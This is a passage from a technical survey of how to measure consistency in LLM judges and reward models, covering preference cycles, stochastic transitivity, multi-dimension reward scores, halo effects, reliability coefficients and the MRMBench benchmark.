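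The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses, but a random sample of triples gives an unbiased estimate of the cycle rate. For any judge, drawing more items at random from a fixed pool leaves the expected rate unchanged. Pokharel and colleagues had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters compare people by their need for housing or emergency care, and the cycle rate stayed about the same as they drew larger groups from the same pool. Any judge should give that result under random sampling, so their contrast with a Bradley-Terry simulation in which the rate falls as items are added isn't evidence about the models.

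On all four datasets, Llama had the fewest cycles of the three models, but Qwen's rankings were the most similar from run to run. A tester who measured only cycles would have picked Llama, even though its rankings were less repeatable than Qwen's.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

A cycle can arise by chance. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with 55% probability. Its underlying preferences have a clear order, but a single round of comparisons produces a cycle almost 25% of the time. To find out whether a judge's contradictions go beyond chance, a tester has to repeat each comparison and estimate the probabilities.

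Strong stochastic transitivity is a condition on those probabilities. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then

$$P(A\succ C)\ \ge\ \max\big\{P(A\succ B),\,P(B\succ C)\big\}$$

For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A should beat C at least 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies this condition. So does any other model that gives each response a fixed score, adds independent noise from the same distribution to each score, and picks the response with the higher total.

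Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the condition on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared every pair of the 50 items in each task. In two tasks, which had correct answers, the models chose the city with more people or the isotope with the longer half-life. In the others, they chose the funnier joke or which of two people a self-driving car should hit. The team used four wordings of each prompt, showed each pair in both orders and labelled the items with random letters.

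Chawla and colleagues measure the average shortfall from the required probability across triples, counting triples that satisfy the condition as zero. Sampling error alone produces some shortfall, so they estimated how much to expect from a judge with a single ranking. They fitted the best rule in which the probability of winning rises with the gap between two items' average win rates, then simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The models' shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case. It remained significantly larger when they analysed one wording and one order at a time, so neither wording nor order is the sole cause.

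A statistically significant effect can be very small. With wording and order fixed, the median excess shortfall was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, but 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. A judge with an excess shortfall as small as Qwen's effectively has a single ranking.

A judge with a single ranking can also violate the test's condition if some comparisons are noisier than others, for instance because two answers in the same format are easier to compare. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate correlated noise from multiple rankings. Their simulation uses average win rates in place of the underlying scores, an approximation that works best when the scores are close together.

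### Splitting preferences into a rankable and a cyclic part

A cycle count gives a narrow preference the same weight as an overwhelming one. A fuller measure uses the margin $m_{ij}$ by which response $i$ beats response $j$, for example in log-odds, where a margin of 1 is a 73% preference and a margin of 2 is 88%. Each margin splits into two parts:

$$m_{ij}=(s_i-s_j)+c_{ij}$$

The score $s_i$ is the average margin of response $i$ over all the responses, counting its margin over itself as zero. The differences between these scores are the rankable part, and the remainder, $c_{ij}$, is the cyclic part.

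Suppose A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2 and C beats A by 1. A's average margin is $(0+2-1)/3$, or 1/3. B's is 0 and C's is −1/3.

| Comparison | Margin | Rankable part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| B over C | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| C over A | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |
| Sum of squares | 9 | 2/3 | 25/3 |

The cyclic part is 5/3 on each edge and accounts for 93% of the squared total. The scores rank A first, but by this measure they explain only 7% of the judge's preferences.

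If the last verdict is reversed, so that A beats C by 1, there is no longer a cycle and the cycle rate misses the remaining inconsistency. Consistent scores would require A to beat C by 4. The cyclic part is still 1 on each edge and makes up 33% of the total. The verdicts also violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least 88% of the time, because A does so only 73% of the time.

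With more than three responses, a tester can calculate the same averages if the judge has compared every pair. If some pairs are missing, the judgements can also contradict one another in loops of four or more responses that a check of every complete triple would miss.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, build this split into a reward model. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model gives each response a score $r$ and a vector $v$, and predicts the log-odds

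$$r_i-r_j+v_i^{\top}W v_j$$

The matrix $W$ changes sign when transposed, so swapping the responses exactly reverses the prediction. The model passes any order-swap test by construction, but it can still represent cycles. In the simplest case, each vector is a direction on a clock face, and a response beats those less than half a turn clockwise from it. Three evenly spaced responses then form a cycle, each beating the next. Direction alone could not let a fourth response beat all three, since they don't fit within half a turn, but a high enough score $r$ could. The model processes each response only once, whereas a judge that compares responses in pairs needs a separate run for each pair.

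The two learned terms match the rankable and cyclic parts described above only if the vectors average to zero. Huang and colleagues fix each vector's length and assume that the directions spread out evenly. If the directions cluster, the vector term also contains some ranking. A tester can avoid this problem by calculating the averages from the model's total margins.

### Ratings that disagree with comparisons

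Generative judges can also rate responses one at a time, and these ratings can contradict their direct comparisons. A judge might give response A a 4 and response B a 3, then choose B when comparing the two. Wang and colleagues count every pair where the ratings and the direct comparison disagree, including pairs with equal ratings where the comparison picks a clear winner. On a five-point scale, the conflict rate was 36.7% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 23.3% for one with 70 billion and 28.0% for GPT-4o.

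Some of these conflicts arise because a five-point scale gives many unequal responses the same rating. The team asked for ratings out of 100 and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gave 70 and 80 equal probability, the result would be 75. The conflict rate fell to 14.9% for the larger Llama model and 22.6% for GPT-4o. A finer scale can't remove the remaining conflicts, which matter when a developer uses ratings to filter training data but comparisons to choose between final answers.

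### Whether cycles are errors

Researchers disagree about how to interpret cycles. Wang and colleagues treat them as faults in the evaluation procedure that better use of the judge's probabilities can fix. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses one of them for each judgement. Huang and colleagues argue that human preferences themselves contain cycles, so a reward model that can't represent cycles fails to capture part of those preferences.

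On factual questions, cycles are clearly errors. Cities have only one true order by population, but the models in Chawla's tests also violated strong stochastic transitivity when comparing them, and the mistakes were concentrated on particular cities. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to have several rankings of the 50 cities. Denver is actually 19th, but some of these rankings put it third and the most common one put it 41st.

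Where people disagree, a cycle in a model's judgements can be accurate, because the majority preferences of the group may themselves be circular. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of rankings to human answers to the car dilemmas. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, gave priority to children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, gave priority to people of high status. The data pool many people's answers, so they don't show that any one person has circular preferences.

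Multiple rankings explain at most part of the models' behaviour. The mixture usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. But for Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, the fitted mixture put all its weight on one ranking, and the model's excess shortfall was still 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for GPT-OSS 20B, whose mixture used nearly four rankings. Something other than switching between rankings must therefore have caused Gemma's violations.

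Cycles are also more likely when the comparison is difficult. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that they are common when the alternatives are nearly equal. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025), which concerns search results, reports that earlier studies found more cycles with smaller models and with complex or subjective tasks. Cycles also occur when a document can be relevant to a query in several valid ways, in which case the judge may be applying a different standard in each comparison.

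Huang and colleagues report that their hybrid model beat a Bradley-Terry model and a purely vector-based one on RewardBench 2, by 1.23% with a small base model, but better benchmark scores don't settle the dispute. They point in particular to its results on questions with tied answers, but ties are different from cycles, and extra components can help a model for other reasons. A more direct test would be to ask people to compare the same triples and check whether their cycles run in the same direction as the judge's. A tester can also tell the judge to use one criterion, such as factual accuracy, and see whether the cycles disappear.

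A cycle causes trouble when a developer needs one winner, whether or not the cycle is real. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and picks a response by comparing two and then comparing the winner with the third. Whichever response is compared last will win, so the developer needs a rule for breaking cycles, such as choosing the response with the highest average margin.

### Training a judge to be consistent

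Liang and colleagues use consistency to train a generative reward model. The model writes eight judgements of each pair of responses. The training procedure averages these judgements, adds the average of the labels it assigned to the pair in earlier rounds, and uses the response favoured by the total as the new label. Judgements that match the label receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive −1. Matching judgements whose written reasons most resemble the others receive a further 0.1.

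This training raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy across five benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%, compared with 72.5% for reinforcement learning on human labels. Without the labels from earlier rounds, accuracy was 70.4%, slightly below the untrained model's. Agreement among current judgements was therefore not enough to improve accuracy, presumably because training also reinforced verdicts that were consistently wrong.

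Much of the benefit was greater consistency. For the smaller Qwen3-4B on RewardBench, ordinary accuracy was 80.3% with this method and 80.0% with human labels. When the model had to be right in both orders, the figures were 74.2% and 71.4%. Liang and colleagues describe the method as free of human labels, but they used human labels to choose the training pairs, dropping those on which the model matched the label in all eight attempts.

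Other developers reward agreement between ratings and comparisons. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) rates two responses and also ranks them. It earns 4 points for the correct ranking and loses 0.5 if its ratings contradict the ranking. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on translation, rewards accurate scores only if their order matches the judge's stated ranking. *FairJudge* (2026) also trains for agreement between comparisons and scores. Once a developer trains a judge to pass a consistency test, a good result on that test is weaker evidence that the judge's decisions are sound.

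### Comparing scores across prompts

A scalar reward model can also fail in a different way, by giving scores that don't mean the same thing for different prompts. Ordinary training on preference pairs doesn't prevent this, because adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores doesn't change the differences between them. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that comparable scores make reinforcement learning more stable and let developers reject bad responses with a single threshold.

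ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures whether a reward model's scores are comparable across prompts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good response scores above a randomly chosen bad one, whichever prompts they answer. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. For example, a model might give the good and bad responses scores of 5 and 4 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. It ranks both pairs correctly, but the good response that scores 1 falls below the bad one that scores 4. Three of the four good-bad combinations are therefore in the right order, and the ROC-AUC is 0.75.

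Unlike the other checks here, this one needs a label for each response. Peng and colleagues took their labels from real conversations with chatbots, where a user's next message may contain thanks or a complaint. A language model classified the messages. Two of the researchers then checked the complaints and removed those that reflected only personal taste, which left 948 responses.

The team also trained a reward model, WildReward, on 186,000 responses, each labelled with one of four levels of user satisfaction. For each response, the model predicts the probability of exceeding level 1, level 2 and level 3, and the score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Because all the labels are on the same scale, the training constrains scores across prompts. WildReward had a clearly higher ROC-AUC than the reward models trained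 on preference pairs.

WildReward's lead may come partly from the choice of test. The training and test responses came from the same collection of conversations, and the team labelled them in much the same way, which favours WildReward over models trained on other data. A model can also get a high ROC-AUC by recognising difficult prompts. If users complain more often about answers to coding questions, a model can do well by giving all coding answers low scores. A tester can check for this by measuring how well a predictor that sees only the prompt predicts the same labels.

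Scores that can be compared across prompts don't guarantee better rankings within a prompt. The 8-billion-parameter version of WildReward scored 86.0% on RewardBench, while the best conventional model in the comparison, which has 70 billion parameters, scored 95.1%. But on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, WildReward scored higher, at 69.7% to 62.8%.

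## Consistency across helpfulness, correctness, safety and other dimensions

A single score doesn't show whether a reward model prefers a response because it is more accurate, safer or just longer. Some developers therefore train reward models to score several qualities separately. This allows new kinds of inconsistency, because two scores for the same quality can disagree, and scores for different qualities can measure the same thing.

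### Combining several scores into one

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets contain ratings for this kind of training. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, explain that ordinary preference data don't record what makes a response better, so a model can learn to reward length alone. They collected 37,000 samples with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. (Coherence here is a quality of the response, not of the reward model.)

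The second dataset, HelpSteer2, has 21,362 responses, and at least three annotators rated each one from 0 to 4. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, trained reward models to predict all five ratings, then combined three of the predictions into one "goodness" score:

$$0.65\times\text{helpfulness}+0.8\times\text{correctness}+0.45\times\text{coherence}$$

These weights were chosen because they best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench, so RewardBench is no longer an independent test of the combined score. Helpfulness and correctness also have a correlation of 0.94 in the human ratings, and together they carry 1.45 of the total weight of 1.9, so about three quarters of the weight goes to two nearly identical quantities.

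ArmoRM, which Razin and colleagues used in place of human judgement, adjusts its weights to the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built it in three steps, described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*.

1. They started from a Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters, froze it, and fitted a new final layer that predicts 19 ratings from eight datasets.
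2. They found that most of the 19 scores were highly correlated with the verbosity score, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each. They set each multiple $\lambda_i$ so that the correlation with verbosity became zero on a reference dataset.
3. They trained a small "gating" network on preference pairs. It reads the prompt and gives each score a weight $g_i(x)$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

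The final reward is

$$R(x,y)=\sum_i g_i(x)\big[r_i(x,y)-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big]$$

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it started from. Its verbosity correction removes the correlation between reward and verbosity only on the reference data, and a policy in training may produce different kinds of responses. The correction also lowers the scores of answers that are better because they are fuller.

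In a weighted sum, a high score for one quality can make up for a low score for another. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. A response that scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety gets 0.76, while one that scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety gets 0.65. The reward model can therefore score safety correctly and still rank the unsafe response first, so a tester has to check the combined ranking as well as the separate scores.

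### Agreement within a quality and separation between qualities

Scores that are meant to measure the same quality should agree, which psychologists call convergent validity. Scores for different qualities should not collapse into one, which they call discriminant validity. In 1959 Campbell and Fiske proposed testing both with a table of correlations that crosses traits with methods of measurement. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies their approach to 56 benchmarks and asks three things of the table:

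- whether measurements of the same concept correlate strongly, whatever the method
- whether they correlate more strongly than measurements of different concepts
- whether measurements of different concepts correlate more than expected when they share a method

ArmoRM's scores could be used to make such a table. It has two helpfulness scores, one based on HelpSteer's human ratings and the other on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback. It also scores two similar qualities, HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness. Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept these scores separate because different judges had used different rubrics. The correlations below are invented to show a good result and a bad one.

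| Pair of scores | Example | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same quality, different source | HelpSteer helpfulness and UltraFeedback helpfulness | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Different quality, same source | HelpSteer helpfulness and HelpSteer correctness | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Different quality, different source | HelpSteer helpfulness and UltraFeedback truthfulness | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the bad result, the scores depend more on the source of the ratings than on the quality being rated. The model has learned what each group of raters likes in general and reports it under several labels. Even the good result would be weak evidence, because all of ArmoRM's scores come from one frozen network, and a bias in that network could raise every correlation in the table. Human ratings, or a reward model trained from a different base model, would make a better second method.

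Different qualities can be correlated. Helpfulness and correctness should be, since a wrong answer is rarely helpful. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) relies on such relations. It describes training a shared network with one output for overall preference and several for separate qualities, and its theory assumes that the combined quality scores rise with overall preference. That assumption can fail for safety, since the most detailed answer to a dangerous request is also the least safe.

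The natural standard is how strongly the qualities correlate in human ratings, but those ratings can correlate more strongly than the qualities themselves do. In HelpSteer2, agreement between annotators was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). If kappa approximates a correlation and annotators' errors are independent, an average over three annotators has a reliability of about 0.92, so two such averages could correlate at no more than 0.92 even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. The actual correlation was 0.943, probably because the same people rated both qualities and a mistake about one carried over to the other. A reward model trained on these ratings will learn that correlation too.

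The choice of human raters also makes a large difference. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares ratings of summaries on four criteria. For each pair of criteria, it calculates Krippendorff's alpha, which normally measures agreement between raters. A high value means the two criteria received very similar ratings.

| Source of ratings | Average over pairs | Average ignoring sign |
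|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.45 | not given here |
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The two language models separated the criteria about as well as the experts did and far better than the crowd workers. The first column overstates the separation because positive and negative values cancel. Krippendorff's alpha also falls when one criterion gets consistently higher ratings than another, even if the two rise and fall together, so a tester should also calculate ordinary correlations.

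### Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis

Cronbach's alpha summarises how strongly a set of scores moves together. For $K$ scores with variances $\sigma_i^2$, whose sum has variance $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$, it is

$$\alpha=\frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

If all the scores have the same variance, this depends only on $K$ and the average correlation $\bar\rho$:

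$$\alpha=\frac{K\bar\rho}{1+(K-1)\bar\rho}$$

Suppose a reward model gives five scores with an average correlation of 0.8. Alpha is then $4/4.2$, or about 0.95, well above the 0.7 that psychologists often treat as acceptable. Alpha would be the same whether the five scores were all good measures of one quality or all reflected the same length bias, because the formula uses only the number of scores and their average correlation.

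A tester can start to separate these explanations by measuring length directly. The correlation that remains between scores $i$ and $j$ once length $L$ is held constant is

$$\rho_{ij\cdot L}=\frac{\rho_{ij}-\rho_{iL}\,\rho_{jL}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{iL}^2)(1-\rho_{jL}^2)}}$$

If every score has a correlation of 0.89 with length, controlling for length removes almost all of the 0.8 correlation between scores. If the correlation with length is only 0.3, the scores still correlate at 0.78 after the same adjustment, so length explains little of their agreement. The scores could still share another superficial preference, such as one for confident wording or neat formatting. Accuracy on labelled pairs may not rule this out either. Chen and colleagues found that predictors using only the surface form of the text reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

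Alpha also rises with the number of scores. With ArmoRM's nineteen scores, an average correlation of just 0.3 would give an alpha of 0.89. A high alpha doesn't mean that the scores measure a single thing. Suppose helpfulness, correctness and coherence correlate at 0.8 with one another, complexity and verbosity also correlate at 0.8, and every correlation between the two groups is 0.2. The average correlation is then 0.44, which gives an alpha of 0.80 even though the scores measure two clearly separate quantities.

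Factor analysis can find these groups. It describes each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus an error of its own:

$$r_i=\lambda_{i1}F_1+\lambda_{i2}F_2+\dots+e_i$$

The analyst looks for the smallest number of factors that reproduces the observed correlations. When all five scores correlate at 0.8 with one another, one factor is enough, and each score has a weight of 0.89 on it. The example with two groups needs two factors. The method doesn't show what the factors represent, so the analyst still has to find out whether the first one is quality or length.

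*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored 210 attempts on five criteria meant to be distinct, but the correlations between them ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, averaging about 0.60. The paper concludes that the rubric probably measures two or three underlying factors, and leaves the factor analysis for later. The average alone doesn't support that number, since a single factor could explain five scores that all correlated at 0.60 with one another. The paper also finds that each criterion still affected which attempts passed. This is possible because two closely related criteria can still disagree in the few cases where the decision depends on them.

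### Halo effects and the essay audit

Scores on different dimensions can move together because of the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences the ratings of separate qualities. For example, a teacher who likes an essay's style may overrate its argument. Psychologists have documented the effect in people since 1920, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had language-model judges assess one criterion at a time to avoid it.

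Halo is hard to measure because essays that are good in one way really do tend to be good in others. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to remove this real overlap before measuring halo. Twelve language-model judges scored 977 Portuguese essays on the five competencies of Brazil's national exam. Only eleven also scored 1,400 English essays, because the provider withdrew the twelfth during the study. Each judge scored every essay at least three times. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data.

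The analysis uses a many-facet Rasch model, which predicts the odds of a rating in category $k$ over the category below:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}}=\theta_n-\alpha_j-\delta_d-\rho_r-\tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of the essay, $\alpha_j$ the severity of the judge, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of the competency, $\rho_r$ the effect of the repetition and $\tau_k$ the threshold for the category. Halo is the average correlation between the model's errors on different competencies. It rises if a judge overrates both an essay's grammar and its argument.

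The judges showed less halo than trained human raters when Sunkavalli had them score the same two sets of English essays on the same traits and analysed everyone together. An earlier comparison had suggested the opposite, but it used different essays for each group. The judges' halo averaged 0.26 on Brazilian essays, while the human raters' averaged 0.15 on the English ones.

| Essays | Judges, median | Judges, range | Two human raters |
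|---|---|---|---|
| English set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| English set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human raters' halo figures rose from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59 only because the analysis now included the judges, so halo figures from different studies are not comparable. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether judges have more halo than people, partly because the second comparison was not pre-registered.

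Asking for each competency in a separate call roughly halved the median halo, from 0.31 to 0.16, and reduced halo for five of the six judges tested. Anyone who uses a generative reward model can easily make this change. However, separate calls also add separate random errors, which by themselves lower the correlations between scores, so a developer should also check that each score agrees better with human ratings.

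The largest difference between judges was in severity. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 below. Correlations with the human scores did not reveal this difference, since all twelve fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Like the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores, a constant difference in severity affects fixed thresholds but not rankings. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Adjusting its scores with 100 human-marked essays cut this to 10%, but it then wrongly passed 16%.

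Severity also changed between versions of the same model. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points, and all five version changes in the study shifted scores by more than chance would explain. Agreement with people also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same.

Repeating the scoring made the judges more consistent without making them accurate. Nine of the twelve judges reached a self-consistency of 0.80 with one scoring, and the other three needed two. On three of the four English essay sets, even the best judge's scores were further from one trained rater's scores than a second trained rater's were. The audit took 110,571 calls and cost about $460, so a developer could afford to repeat it for each new judge.

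### The item-response study

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, also treat judges as measuring instruments, but vary the instructions. They gave each judge the original prompt and three altered versions, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms for a few words. They then fitted a graded response model, in which the chance that response $j$ gets a rating of at least $k$ under prompt $p$ is

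$$P(Y_{pj}\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_p(\theta_j-b_{pk})}}$$

The quality $\theta_j$ of a response is the same under every prompt. The prompt determines how sharply ratings change with quality ($a_p$) and the thresholds between adjacent ratings ($b_{pk}$).

Two statistics come out of this. Prompt consistency, $C_V$, measures how much the spread of quality among responses with the same rating varies from prompt to prompt, so lower is better. Marginal reliability is the share of variance in the quality estimates that isn't estimation error:

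$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_j)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma_j^2]}$$

Choi and colleagues treat a $C_V$ of up to 0.10 and a $\rho$ of at least 0.70 as acceptable. They tested seven judges on several tasks, including HelpSteer2's five qualities. No judge passed on all five. GPT-4o passed on helpfulness and verbosity, and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on helpfulness and correctness. Reliability figures differed clearly between qualities.

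| Quality | Lowest $\rho$ | Highest $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Correctness | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Coherence | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Complexity | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Verbosity | 0.74 | 0.87 |

Reporting one reliability figure for all of a reward model's scores would hide these differences. In a separate test on dialogue, more detailed instructions made judges less sensitive to the prompt's wording, and a five-point scale gave higher reliability than a three-point one.

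The second stage of the study compares judges' quality estimates with people's using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which the judge's estimates would have to move to have the same distribution as the human ones. The judges' estimates were closest to the human ones for coherence, although every judge had failed the reliability threshold for it. The distance doesn't depend on which response got which estimate. A judge that assigned the human estimates to responses at random would have a distance of zero, so the distance can't replace a correlation or an accuracy score. For text, the correlations between judges' and people's ratings were between 0.2 and 0.5.

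### Why reliability coefficients can describe the test instead of the judge

Zhu raises the main objection to using alpha and similar coefficients in this way. In the test on short science answers, Claude Haiku 4.5's marks and the correct marks both gave a coefficient of 0.52. That coefficient was KR-20, which is Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items:

$$\text{KR-20}=\frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

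where $p_j$ is the share of answers marked as containing item $j$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the total marks. Each answer contained a random selection of ten statements. In the correct marks, the average correlation between statements was only 0.098, and the formula for alpha turns this into 0.52. The value comes from how Zhu put the answers together. Even a perfect marker would get it.

The coefficient has no term for the judge, because a single judge with a single prompt marked everything. The judge's errors are therefore mixed with real differences between answers, and can even raise the coefficient. Almost all of Haiku's mistakes were false acceptances, as it accepted 10.4% of missing statements and rejected 0.1% of those present. The mistakes were also concentrated in certain answers and questions. Independent mistakes at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47,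 but this concentration brought it back to 0.52.

The choice of answers has a larger effect. If all the answers contain about the same number of correct statements, the marks have few real differences to agree on, and the coefficient is near zero however good the judge is. If some answers are much better than others, the coefficient rises. This is why the coefficient varied widely in Zhu's simulations even at a fixed error rate. More varied answers can also hide a higher error rate. The coefficient was 0.451 for a judge with 10% errors on one set of answers, and 0.457 for a judge with 20% errors on a more varied set.

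Comparing judges on the same answers removes the effect of the test set, but a judge with concentrated errors may still get a higher coefficient than a more accurate one. The problem is not limited to KR-20. Zhu also tested a dependability index that people may mistake for the share of correct pass-or-fail decisions. At a pass mark of five statements, the judge made the right decision 92.8% of the time, but the index was 0.60 for the judge's marks and 0.54 for the correct marks.

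The objection also applies to the item-response study. Choi and colleagues take a $\rho$ below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, but $\rho$ also falls when the responses are alike. This may have happened with coherence, where HelpSteer2's responses averaged 3.64 out of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.65, compared with 1.27 for helpfulness. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because human ratings of complexity varied almost as little, with a standard deviation of 0.70, and complexity had the highest reliability of all.

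Zhu's first remedy is to calculate every coefficient on the correct labels as well as on the judge's. The coefficient on the correct labels is what an error-free judge would get on the same responses. For a reward model with several scores, this means calculating the correlations between qualities in the human ratings as well as in the model's scores. If helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in both, the model has reproduced the correlation in its labels. If the correlation is 0.5 in the ratings and 0.9 in the model's scores, the model has merged two qualities that people distinguish.

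Matching coefficients still don't show that the judge is accurate, as Haiku's example shows. Zhu recommends reporting the rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected items, which describe the judge directly. These rates can also be more useful, since 25 of Haiku's 85 errors fell on five of the 130 checklist lines, and a developer could rewrite those five. Qualities such as helpfulness have no labels that are correct by construction, and the human ratings may have their own halo effect. Having different people rate each quality would reduce that effect.

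The second remedy is to vary the judge's instructions and measure how much the scores change. Repeating the same prompt isn't enough. In an earlier pilot, Haiku gave identical scores twice, so it would count as perfectly reliable by that test even if the scores were wrong. The proposed study has a judge score the same 210 responses under three wordings and splits the variance into parts for the response, the wording and the remaining error. Three wordings are too few to estimate the variance due to wording precisely. In 200 simulated studies of a judge whose scores depended on the wording but were otherwise fixed, the estimate averaged 0.18, with a standard deviation just as large. Scalar reward models usually have no instructions to vary, so the variation has to come from retraining them.

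### Testing each quality against labels with MRMBench

MRMBench, the benchmark in *Probing Preference Representations*, tests six qualities separately, each against its own labels. The labels for harmlessness come from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, and those for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity come from HelpSteer. For each quality, the tester freezes the reward model and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's final internal vector. The score is the classifier's accuracy on about 1,000 test responses. MRMBench can therefore test an ordinary scalar reward model, which doesn't score each quality separately.

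The easy version has two classes per task, such as harmful and harmless. The hard version adds a class in between, such as "minorly harmful". The table shows percentage accuracies for four of the reward models and for a baseline built on the same Llama model as the best of the four.

| Model and version | Harmless | Helpful | Correct | Coherent | Complex | Verbose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
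| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, easy | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 | 79.6 |
| Eurus-RM-7B, easy | 82.2 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 90.9 | 82.2 | 78.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, easy | 67.3 | 70.9 | 74.5 | 72.6 | 90.9 | 81.2 | 76.2 |
| RM-Gemma-2B, easy | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B baseline, easy | 80.4 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 89.1 | 79.1 | 75.2 |
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, hard | 87.3 | 71.8 | 51.5 | 68.6 | 59.6 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
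| Eurus-RM-7B, hard | 79.8 | 72.8 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 59.3 | 65.3 | 66.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, hard | 79.3 | 71.7 | 28.2 | 21.4 | 38.2 | 62.5 | 50.2 |
| RM-Gemma-2B, hard | 45.5 | 71.7 | 27.2 | 21.5 | 38.2 | 62.1 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B baseline, hard | 75.6 | 64.1 | 46.5 | 67.6 | 56.1 | 61.9 | 62.0 |

No reward model ranked near the top on every quality. The researchers suggest that the training data emphasise some qualities over others, or that current training methods don't balance them well.

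Some of these accuracies are probably weak evidence about the reward models. Five models, three of them in the table, scored exactly 90.9% for complexity on the easy version, and RM-Mistral and RM-Gemma have nearly the same results on every task except harmlessness. This would happen if the classifiers put almost every response in one class. The team merged labels partly to balance the classes, but the repeated figures suggest that the test sets are still unbalanced. If 90.9% of the responses belong to one class, GPM's 91.1% is hardly better than always predicting that class. Reporting the accuracy of this baseline next to each score would show whether the classifiers do any better.

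MRMBench also doesn't test whether a model represents the qualities separately. In the original HelpSteer ratings, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.85, so a classifier can predict correctness fairly well from signs of helpfulness. A stricter test would use only responses whose two labels differ, such as a correct answer to the wrong question. A successful classifier also shows only that the internal vector contains the information, and the reward model's score may not depend on it.

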